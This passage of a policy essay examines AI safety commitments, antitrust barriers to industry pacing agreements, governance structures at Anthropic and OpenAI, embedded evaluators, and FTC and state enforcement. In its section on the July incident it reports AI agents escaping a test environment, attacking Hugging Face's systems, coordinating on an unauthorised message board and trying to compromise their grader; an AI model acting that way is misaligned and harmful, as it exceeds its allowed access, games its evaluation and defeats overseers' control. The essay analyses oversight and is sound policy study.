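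The appendix requires no delay when several developers are close together and at least one has weak safeguards, which is the most likely state of the industry. Anthropic declared in November that it had met its research threshold, and Amodei has described the leading American developers as rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). With rivals that close, Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence that none will soon catch up, and one rival with weak safeguards is enough to remove the duty to match the careful ones.

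Anthropic may still delay voluntarily, as it did when it postponed its next training run. If it goes ahead partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it has to compare its safeguards with theirs in its Risk Report and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. It has also promised to acknowledge when its own models pose significant risks in absolute terms. These duties preserve some of the candour METR wanted, but they don't include the direct warning to state authorities.

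Anthropic's own policy suggests that third parties should ultimately decide which developers have to make a case for safety and which cases are good enough. Unlike a competitor, a third party could see several companies' confidential evidence, so it would be a better judge.

### A model of voluntary pledges

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models when a pledge might change a race even though rivals are free to refuse it. Two developers race over an average of 100 rounds for a large prize. In each round, a safe developer pays a cost and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, s. The faster developer wins the prize, and they share it if they finish together. An unsafe winner has a probability q of a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained.

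If the prize is large enough to outweigh the other payoffs, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones when s(1 − q) is greater than 1, where q is the risk of disaster. With s = 1.5, the value used for most of the results, this happens when the risk is below one third. When the risk is above about 78 per cent, developers choose safety without any rules, because unsafe developers lose the prize so often. Between those levels, developers would be better off if both were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads.

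Han and colleagues then let the developers pledge to be safe, but the pledge takes effect only if both accept it. If a developer breaks the pledge, either its partner or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A partner that punishes usually slows itself down too. Developers that refuse to pledge can take risks openly without penalty.

Han and colleagues calculated which strategies would prevail in a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whoever is doing well. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, the developers that prevailed were conditional pledgers, which acted safely with a partner who also pledged, punished a partner who cheated, and acted unsafely against anyone who refused to pledge. Refusing gave no advantage because the rival then moved just as fast. At higher levels of risk, the most common strategy was to act safely without pledging. When the risk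 was low, open risk-takers prevailed, which in this model is the best result for the developers. Punishing all unsafe behaviour, whether or not the developer had pledged, suppressed useful risk-taking when the risk was low.

The results depended on the penalty. When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers made pledges and then broke them. Halving an institution's penalty also made the pledges less effective in the middle range.

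The model supports the idea that conditional promises with real penalties can spread without compulsion, but it relies on favourable assumptions. It assumes that all cheating is detected, whereas in the earlier example the agreement failed once detection fell below two thirds. It also limits each race to two developers, so no third company can profit while two that have pledged slow down. Han and colleagues expect larger groups to behave similarly, but leave pledges among many developers to future work.

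In the model, a disaster also hurts only the developer that took the risk. If a frontier AI system caused a catastrophe, most victims would have had no share in the prize. Counting their losses would shrink the range in which taking risks is best for everyone and weaken the case for letting developers opt out.

### The July incident and the call to pace

In July 2026 OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. The law firm Holland & Knight reports that about 1,200 AI agents escaped their closed test environment. Roughly 95 per cent of them ran on an unreleased research model. Hundreds attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to compromise the system grading them. The American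 Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says they apparently believed that Hugging Face held some of the answers.

OpenAI slowed its own work in response. It paused training on GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, for a little over two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-September.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) used the incident to argue in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry should slow down. The damage had been small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet. He also said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. In 2023, when others called for a pause, he had thought models were too simple for researchers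 to learn much from the extra time. He now believes even a year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that OpenAI deliberately switched off its usual safeguards for the test, and that Amodei does not explain how he reached his forecast. Both points are fair. The incident shows that a leading developer lost control of its agents during a test, but it is weak evidence for a particular date.

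Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
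3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In the race example, evaluators raise the chance of detection, and an agreement between developers could provide the penalty. Holland & Knight says such an agreement could require a model that reaches a given capability to pass specified safety checks before developers work on it further. It could also limit the computing power they use for training, or the use of AI to improve AI.

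Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, wrote only "Dario is right". The conditional commitment worked roughly as intended with Altman, since one company's offer brought a matching offer within hours. But Altman matched the least demanding step. Neither he nor Musk agreed to limit how fast their companies would go, and Musk promised nothing. Musk also had a commercial reason to be friendly, since Anthropic was a major customer for his data centres, according to IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*.

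Altman added the next day that companies did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reports that he also stressed that pacing did not mean stopping. President Trump rejected any significant slowdown because of competition with China.

Even developers willing to accept a speed limit would have trouble checking whether others kept to it. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares the problem with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. If developers had to rely on outside observation, p might be far below two thirds. Evaluators inside the companies could raise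 p, but only at companies that let them in.

Developers that stay out are a problem for any voluntary version of the plan. Amodei accepts this. In a passage quoted by The American Conservative, he calls regulation the most effective method because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". In his second essay, in November, he asks Congress for a legal speed limit.

### Why antitrust law stands in the way

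Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. As Holland & Knight explains, courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal "per se", without asking whether the agreement did any good. These include agreements to fix prices or restrict output. Courts judge many other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition.

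A pacing agreement could count as an output restriction, because competitors would be agreeing to improve their products more slowly. Holland & Knight thinks that if a court saw the agreement only as an output restriction, no safety justification would be likely to save it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous structures, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence.

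Developers would therefore face less legal risk if they funded safety research together but each set its own timetable. But with independent timetables, A's slowdown would no longer depend on B's, and that dependence is what changes the race. Appendix A carries less legal risk because Anthropic adopted it alone and Section 1 applies only to agreements. If several developers negotiated matching appendices, a court might well find that they had made an agreement.

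Antitrust law also weakens the penalty for breaking a pacing agreement. Courts generally refuse to enforce a contract that illegally restrains trade, so a developer that broke the agreement would probably owe its partners nothing. A developer that kept it could face claims from the government and customers. In the race example, the law would reduce both the penalty for cheating and the benefit of pacing together.

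Agreements to slow down together are legally suspect for good reason. In the example, both developers gain from one, as two firms in an ordinary cartel would, but the payoffs leave out customers, who might wait longer for better medicine or pay more for weaker models. Il Foglio argues that Anthropic wants governments to impose its own costs on its rivals, and the investor Michael Burry called the proposal self-serving. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, said that if Anthropic and OpenAI are worried about superintelligence, they can simply agree not to build it. But such an agreement could land the two companies in court.

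Amodei asked for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety without breaking the law. Governments would only have to permit the talks, not take part in them. But unless the waiver also made the resulting agreement enforceable, a developer could still break the agreement without penalty.

A safe harbour would set out in advance which kinds of cooperation are lawful. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research some protection. Courts must judge it under the rule of reason, and partners who notify the government do not face triple damages. Holland & Knight considers this only partial protection for pacing. Congress could extend it to specified safety limits while continuing to ban agreements on prices or customers, which would ease some of the concern about a cartel.

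A government mediator could do more by deciding which developers count as relevant competitors, examining evidence that they would never show each other, and ruling on whether the condition for slowing down had been met. It could also stop the largest companies from writing terms that mainly hurt newcomers. The companies would need formal legal authority for this, because officials' informal approval does not protect them. The Supreme Court ruled this way in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), when oil companies defended their scheme to raise petrol prices by arguing that federal officials had known about it.

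An American waiver would not protect the same companies in Europe. Constantin notes that the European Union abolished individual exemptions from its competition rules in 2004 and has since written only one soft safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors, which covers sustainability.

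## Trusts, charters and founders' shares

A company can also bind itself by changing its legal structure, which raises no antitrust problem because it needs no agreement between competitors. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive. If the board holds back a profitable product, shareholders who object can elect a different board. Founders who want to protect such decisions from investors can change what the directors must aim for, who elects them, and how many votes it takes to rewrite these rules.

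Anthropic changed its directors' duties by becoming a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must run it for its shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people the company affects and against its purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic also warns investors that this purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). Someone who bought shares after that warning would struggle to persuade a court that a delay for safety had wronged them.

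The status permits a delay but does not require one. A board that weighs the same interests and decides to release has also done its duty, and Delaware law protects directors who were well informed and had no personal stake. Only shareholders can sue over how the board balances these interests, so the people the mission is meant to benefit cannot enforce it. The status is also fairly easy to drop. Delaware used to require a two-thirds vote of shareholders, but since 2020 an ordinary majority has been enough once the board agrees, unless the company's charter requires more.

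Share classes can do more, because they change who chooses the board. A company can issue one class of shares that earns profits but carries no votes, and another that earns no profits but elects most of the directors. Its charter can then protect these rights by requiring a supermajority to change them. If the threshold is 85 per cent, anyone with slightly more than 15 per cent of the votes can block a change; if it is two thirds, opponents need more than a third.

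Some founders go further and appoint a mission guardian, a person or body with legal power to override investors to protect the company's stated mission. Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter know of only three companies whose guardians had a mission sharply at odds with investors' interests from the start: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic (*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, 2026). Mission-driven bodies also control Bosch and Patagonia, but those companies have no outside investors. Hershey and Novo Nordisk do, but their controlling foundations mostly want what the investors want.

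### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's guardians are the five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. They are supposed to have no financial stake in the company and to know about fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Anthropic chose the first trustees in 2023. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors to one-year terms, and shareholders have no vote in these elections.

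The trust owns a single Class T share, which earns no profits and carries no vote on most matters but lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves and, under the registration statement, have no authority over strategy or daily management. Their influence depends on choosing directors who will use the board's powers as the trustees want.

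A trust's control of a board also depends on filling its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a LessWrong post by a writer using the name loops, lists who held each of the seven board seats in early October 2026, shortly before Anthropic listed its shares. Common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and preferred shareholders had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust could fill the other four seats, but one of its directors had resigned in May and the trustees had not replaced him. That left three directors from each side for more than four months. The charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties, so he would have had the deciding vote whenever the board split along those lines.

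Shareholders could not abolish the trust just by amending the charter. loops found that converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent as well as large majorities of several classes of shares. But the separate trust agreement contained "failsafe" provisions. As Anthropic described them when it announced the trust in 2023, they let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained the right to appoint more directors. Anthropic reasoned that by then it would have more experience with the design and less need to revise it, and that the stakes would be higher.

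This was a sensible way to handle an untested institution, since a mistake would be easiest to correct while the trust had little power. But Anthropic's announcement did not give the percentages needed for an override. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each of the seven founders held between 3.6 and 3.7 per cent of the company's Class A stock before the listing, or about a quarter between them. In a vote that counted only this stock, the founders could have blocked an override that needed 80 per cent, but not one that needed two thirds.

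### What the 2026 listing changed

In a November 2026 offering, investors bought 1.127 billion Class A shares in Anthropic at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion of stock (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's founders received a majority of the general votes through one new Class F share, although a sale that large would normally weaken founders' control of a company.

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights | Share in profits? |
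|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One vote per share on general matters | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, which belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of all votes on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |
| N | Strategic partners such as Google and Amazon | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

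General matters include electing the directors the trust does not choose. The Class F share keeps its 50.1 per cent of the vote however many Class A shares the company issues. According to Financial Express, the founders' Class A shares give each of them another 1.6 per cent of the total vote, so the seven together have about 61 per cent of the vote on general matters.

Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven founders can decide how Founder LLC votes. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes generally follow those of Class A. Dario Amodei therefore needs three colleagues to agree with him, which is more of a check than most founders with special shares face, though it is less of a check on the group. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes Anthropic justifying the arrangement by calling the seven "distinctly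 equipped to be stewards of our mission".

The arrangement has no fixed end date, but it starts to wind down if fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row. The Class F and Class E shares then disappear after a 450-day transition, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third of the board up for election each year. A buyer who acquired most of the Class A stock would need years to replace even the minority of directors whom shareholders elect. The seven founders have kept a great deal of control for themselves and set tighter limits on their successors, as lock-in theory would predict of founders who expect to stay.

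The listing also changed who can overrule the trust. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can overrule it by combining their Class F and Class E votes. An employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. That may favour people who care about the mission, because they have given up the personal profit on those shares. Their chosen charities still receive more if the share price rises, however.

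### Who could undo a delay

Suppose Anthropic's board votes to hold back a finished model for six months, but the chief executive and most public shareholders want to release it.

| Who wants to end the delay | What they could do | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Argue for release and vote as a director | The board can outvote and dismiss him |
| Public shareholders | Sell their shares, sue, or vote against directors | They lack the votes, and the law gives the board wide discretion |
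| Founder LLC | Replace the directors it elects | They are a minority of the board |
| The trust | Replace its own directors with people who favour release | The trustees would have to want the release |
| Founders and employees together | Overrule the trust, then change the board | Both groups would have to agree |

The delay looks safe from public shareholders as long as the trust supports it, but less safe from people inside the company, who could target the trust itself. Money also limits how long the board could maintain the delay. Anthropic owes about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts that it cannot cancel, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Mowshowitz quotes. That averages $45–64 billion a year, whether or not the company has a new model to sell. With about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end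 of June, it could probably afford a six-month delay. A delay of several years might require it to raise more money from investors, who could refuse to fund a longer one.

If the board approves a release that the trustees consider reckless, the trustees have no general veto. Certain Risk Reports need their approval, but only under a policy that the board can amend. To stop the release any other way, they would have to learn about the plan, find new directors and install them before the launch. Protecting a board's decision to delay is much easier, since the trustees only have to leave their directors in place.

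### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors once had more power than Anthropic's trustees. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the subsidiary in which Microsoft and others had invested. The directors chose their own successors, and investors had no vote. On 17 November 2023 the directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

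More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. No court or shareholder vote had overruled the board. The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but employees and a major investor could make it ruinous to use that power.

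Fried and Reiter argue that the directors dismissed Altman at least partly because they thought OpenAI's safety mission required it, but that the dismissal harmed that mission. Altman returned, and the most safety-minded researchers eventually left, some to start companies that could compete with OpenAI. The directors' motive is less clear than this account suggests. A law firm hired by OpenAI's new board concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety. The new board had an interest in that conclusion, but the episode is still a poor test of what happens when guardians try to stop a dangerous model, and better evidence of how employees may respond when guardians remove a popular chief executive.

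In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Both officials oversee charities and could have challenged the plan in court.

OpenAI's restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26 per cent of a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through its right to appoint and remove directors, which does not depend on the size of its stake.

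The attorneys general let the plan proceed in return for several undertakings. On questions of safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission. This is stricter than the duty of Anthropic's directors, who must also weigh their shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to a model or halt its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance.

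If OpenAI Group's board delayed a model, Microsoft and the other investors could not elect new directors to release it, though the Foundation could. The committee could block a dangerous model that the board wanted to release without having to replace any directors, which is a more direct power than any Anthropic's trustees have.

The main weakness is that the Foundation and the company shared most of their directors. At the time of the restructuring, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The undertakings required at least one more such director within a year, but two people cannot outvote the rest of the board. The Foundation's directors may therefore have to decide whether to overrule a decision they made as directors of the company. An attorney general is more clearly external. OpenAI cannot rewrite its undertakings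 to Delaware and California by itself, whereas Anthropic can rewrite its own Responsible Scaling Policy.

OpenAI accepted a charity's legal obligations in 2015, when there was little money to be made, and could not easily discard them ten years later. It did not choose this constraint the way a founder chooses a trust. Fried and Reiter count only Ben & Jerry's and Anthropic as having deliberately chosen their guardians.

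### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

When Unilever, the consumer-goods company, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to keep an independent board at the ice cream maker. Unilever would appoint two of the eleven directors, and the other nine would choose their own colleagues and successors. The board was primarily responsible for Ben & Jerry's social mission and for protecting the integrity of its brand. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

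The two sides kept their disputes private for about twenty years. The board says its objections persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. In 2021 the board decided that selling ice cream in the West Bank was inconsistent with the brand. That July, Ben & Jerry's announced over Unilever's objections that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, which expired at the end of 2022.

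At least half a dozen American states responded by ordering their pension funds to sell their Unilever securities. The licensee, Avi Zinger, sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him the Hebrew trademarks and everything else he needed to make and sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the West Bank. The independent directors had set out to end the sales, but by the time they went to court in July, the deal had closed and Zinger no longer needed their consent to continue.

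Fried and Reiter call this outcome "double trouble" because the guardians harmed investors and set back their own cause. They note that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement. But Unilever also published disappointing results around then, so the boycott may explain only a small part of the fall. Fried discloses serving as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

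A commentary in Fortune (2026) takes the opposite view, that the experiment worked until the owners dismantled it. It credits Ben & Jerry's with helping restore voting rights to more than 1.5 million people in Florida and improving conditions for over 200 farm workers in the Northeast. It blames Unilever and Magnum, the ice cream company Unilever spun off in 2025, for removing independent directors and withholding money from the Ben & Jerry's Foundation. Unilever says it cut the funding because the foundation's trustees resisted an audit.

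Neither account shows that the company would have done less good without a protected board, since its founders had run it on similar principles before the sale. The dispute does show how an owner can bypass guardians who control a company's mission but not its assets. Unilever could transfer the Israeli business to someone else without persuading or removing the board. An AI company's owners could similarly try moving a model to another company. Anthropic's charter, as loops describes it, requires the company to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model, which would at least give the trustees a chance to act first.

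### Should investors be able to dismiss the guardians?

Critics of mission guardians usually expect them to do too little, because the company needs investors' money and its employees own shares. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can also do too much. They call guardians "agents without principals", since nobody outside can vote them out and no pay scheme can reward them for benefiting humanity. A guardian who misjudges what the mission requires may therefore damage both the company and the mission.

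Fried and Reiter's remedy is an investor override, or "kill switch", like the one in Anthropic's original trust agreement. A large supermajority of investors could dismiss the guardians if their decisions became too costly. Investors would then have less reason to avoid the company, so founders would have less reason to do without guardians. After the trouble at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, Fried and Reiter expect few companies to choose guardians whom investors cannot dismiss. They also doubt that guardians at one or two companies would benefit society much, because other companies would take the opportunities those companies passed up.

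The case against the override is that it removes the commitment when it is most needed. Suppose a short delay would cost shareholders 2 per cent of the company's value, while abandoning a dangerous line of research would cost them 60 per cent. Few shareholders would campaign against the guardians over the delay, but nearly all might over the abandoned research. The guardians could then insist on small sacrifices but not on the large one that might justify having them. Fried and Reiter accept that an override makes guardians more likely to do too little.

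A high threshold helps if some shareholders will stand by the guardians even if they lose a great deal by it. Before the listing, Anthropic's founders were the obvious candidates. They could have protected the trust from other investors if the threshold was high enough, but such a rule does little to restrain the founders themselves, because it relies on their votes.

If Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, the listing made that problem worse. Fried and Reiter defended the override as protection for outside investors, but the people who can now use it are the founders and their employees. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all employees sided with the chief executive against the board. If Anthropic's did the same, the trustees could lose their power to the people they were trying to restrain.

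## Outside evaluators, auditors and statutes

Anthropic's trustees can replace directors only if they learn in time that something is wrong, and most of what they learn comes from the company itself. Outside evaluators can investigate directly, but AI companies gave them little to examine until the autumn of 2026. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research, judging whether Anthropic's argument was sound. METR also promised to publish another review if Anthropic changed the public text in ways that affected METR's opinion.

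After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI went further and let three outside researchers investigate on its premises. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had two days at first and six in all. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

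### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Amodei promised to bring in embedded evaluators (outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access), and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. METR's standard, quoted in Mother Jones, is that such access should ideally be "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including access to training code.

Anthropic and OpenAI both had agreements with outside evaluators in place by mid-November. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared trade secrets would leak, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. OpenAI signed with four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good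 Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms, the most detailed that any of the four has published.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Company laptops, office space and internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
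| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR as colleagues | Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with staff who are not on an approved list |
| Redaction | Narrow categories only; METR can dispute a cut in public | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable; Apollo can explain what a cut does to its conclusions |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports; Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof to publish what staff tell it |

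Anthropic's terms come much closer to the September promise, but they apply to only one evaluator. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report, is in the lowest and needs the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI let in more organisations but gave each a narrower job. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish results. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October.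 OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), explains that the company can also ask assessors to delay publication.

The restriction on using what employees say could matter a great deal. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitoring system during a training run. Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds its own proof, such as a gap in the logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers would not learn what the engineer said.

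Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but concludes that they do not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented them as supporting its commitments under the White House accord, which are weaker than that pledge.

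Anthropic likened its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. But those inspectors work for the regulator, which can act on what they find, and a bank cannot choose or dismiss them. Anthropic chose METR, and the terms Reuters describes do not limit its freedom to end the arrangement. Apollo's work at OpenAI ends after four months unless OpenAI invites it back. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies because they want more work from those companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

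Evaluators like these make a breach easier to detect, but the only penalty they add is bad publicity, and under the reported terms no evaluator can stop a training run or a release. A company that shut its evaluators out would also get some bad publicity, which modestly discourages companies from ending the contracts.

### When a broken promise is deceptive

A government agency can punish a company for misleading the public about a voluntary commitment. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement on deception, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their choices. If a company advertised a hacking test for every new model but skipped the test without saying so, the lack of a law requiring it would be a weak defense.

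This law works much better against companies that secretly break a promise than against those that openly withdraw one. When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026, it published the new policy and its reasons. To call the old promise deceptive, the FTC would probably need evidence that Anthropic had misled people while the promise stood, for example by never intending to keep it. Another limit is that the law protects consumers, and a promise about internal training runs may not affect anyone's decision to buy a subscription.

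The FTC's penalties are limited too. A first case usually ends in an order to stop, and the company pays fines only if it later disobeys. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court took away the agency's quickest way to recover money for consumers.

The White House accord may have given the FTC more promises to enforce. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, suggests that because the commitments are public, the agency could punish a signatory that breaks them. It adds that the accord doesn't specify who decides whether a company's controls are "robust", whether a clean audit protects the company from a lawsuit, or what the sanctions would be. Cato worries that this vagueness gives the government wide scope to punish companies it dislikes. The opposite risk is that the agency does nothing. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has described the companies'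 safety campaign as a way of shutting out competitors, according to the newsletter AI Central.

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. About two weeks later it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) notes that the agency had not said whether it had found any violation. The investigation shows that the FTC can demand internal documents that an embedded evaluator might never see, but it has not yet shown that the FTC will punish a company for breaking a safety promise.

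California has gone further by suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the suit on 16 November, the day OpenAI announced its four assessors, under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the suit's central claim about deception is that OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. Bonta's office also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing.

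That claim is about what OpenAI was doing at the time, which should be easier to prove than an intention to break a promise later. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Either remedy could cost far more than a fine. OpenAI says it has investigated the incident openly and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has found. No court has yet tested the allegations.

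### Statutes that require companies to keep their word

Under deception law, a prosecutor has to show that a company misled people. California's SB 53 removes that requirement for developers with revenue above $500 million by making it a violation to break their own published framework. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the state trusts companies to design their own precautions because they hold most of the technical expertise, then checks what they report and uses the evidence to write better rules later.

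The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the use of outside assessors, protection of model weights, and risks from models that the company uses only internally. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risks from internal use every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the company specifies. Staff who work on risks from the company's models can report violations to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate.

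Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens someone's life. But a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to evade monitoring, if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody, so the loss-of-control category probably would not have covered it. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to consider adding such incidents to the definition of a critical safety incident, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026).

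New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold. Large developers must register with a new state office, publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

It is less clear whether New York will fine a company for breaking its own framework. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that a company must have put its framework into practice. But the governor's announcement, EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, mentions penalties only for missing reports and false statements. A company that ignored its framework might therefore be less likely to be fined if it admitted this than if it claimed to comply.

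### An audit law that requires no audits

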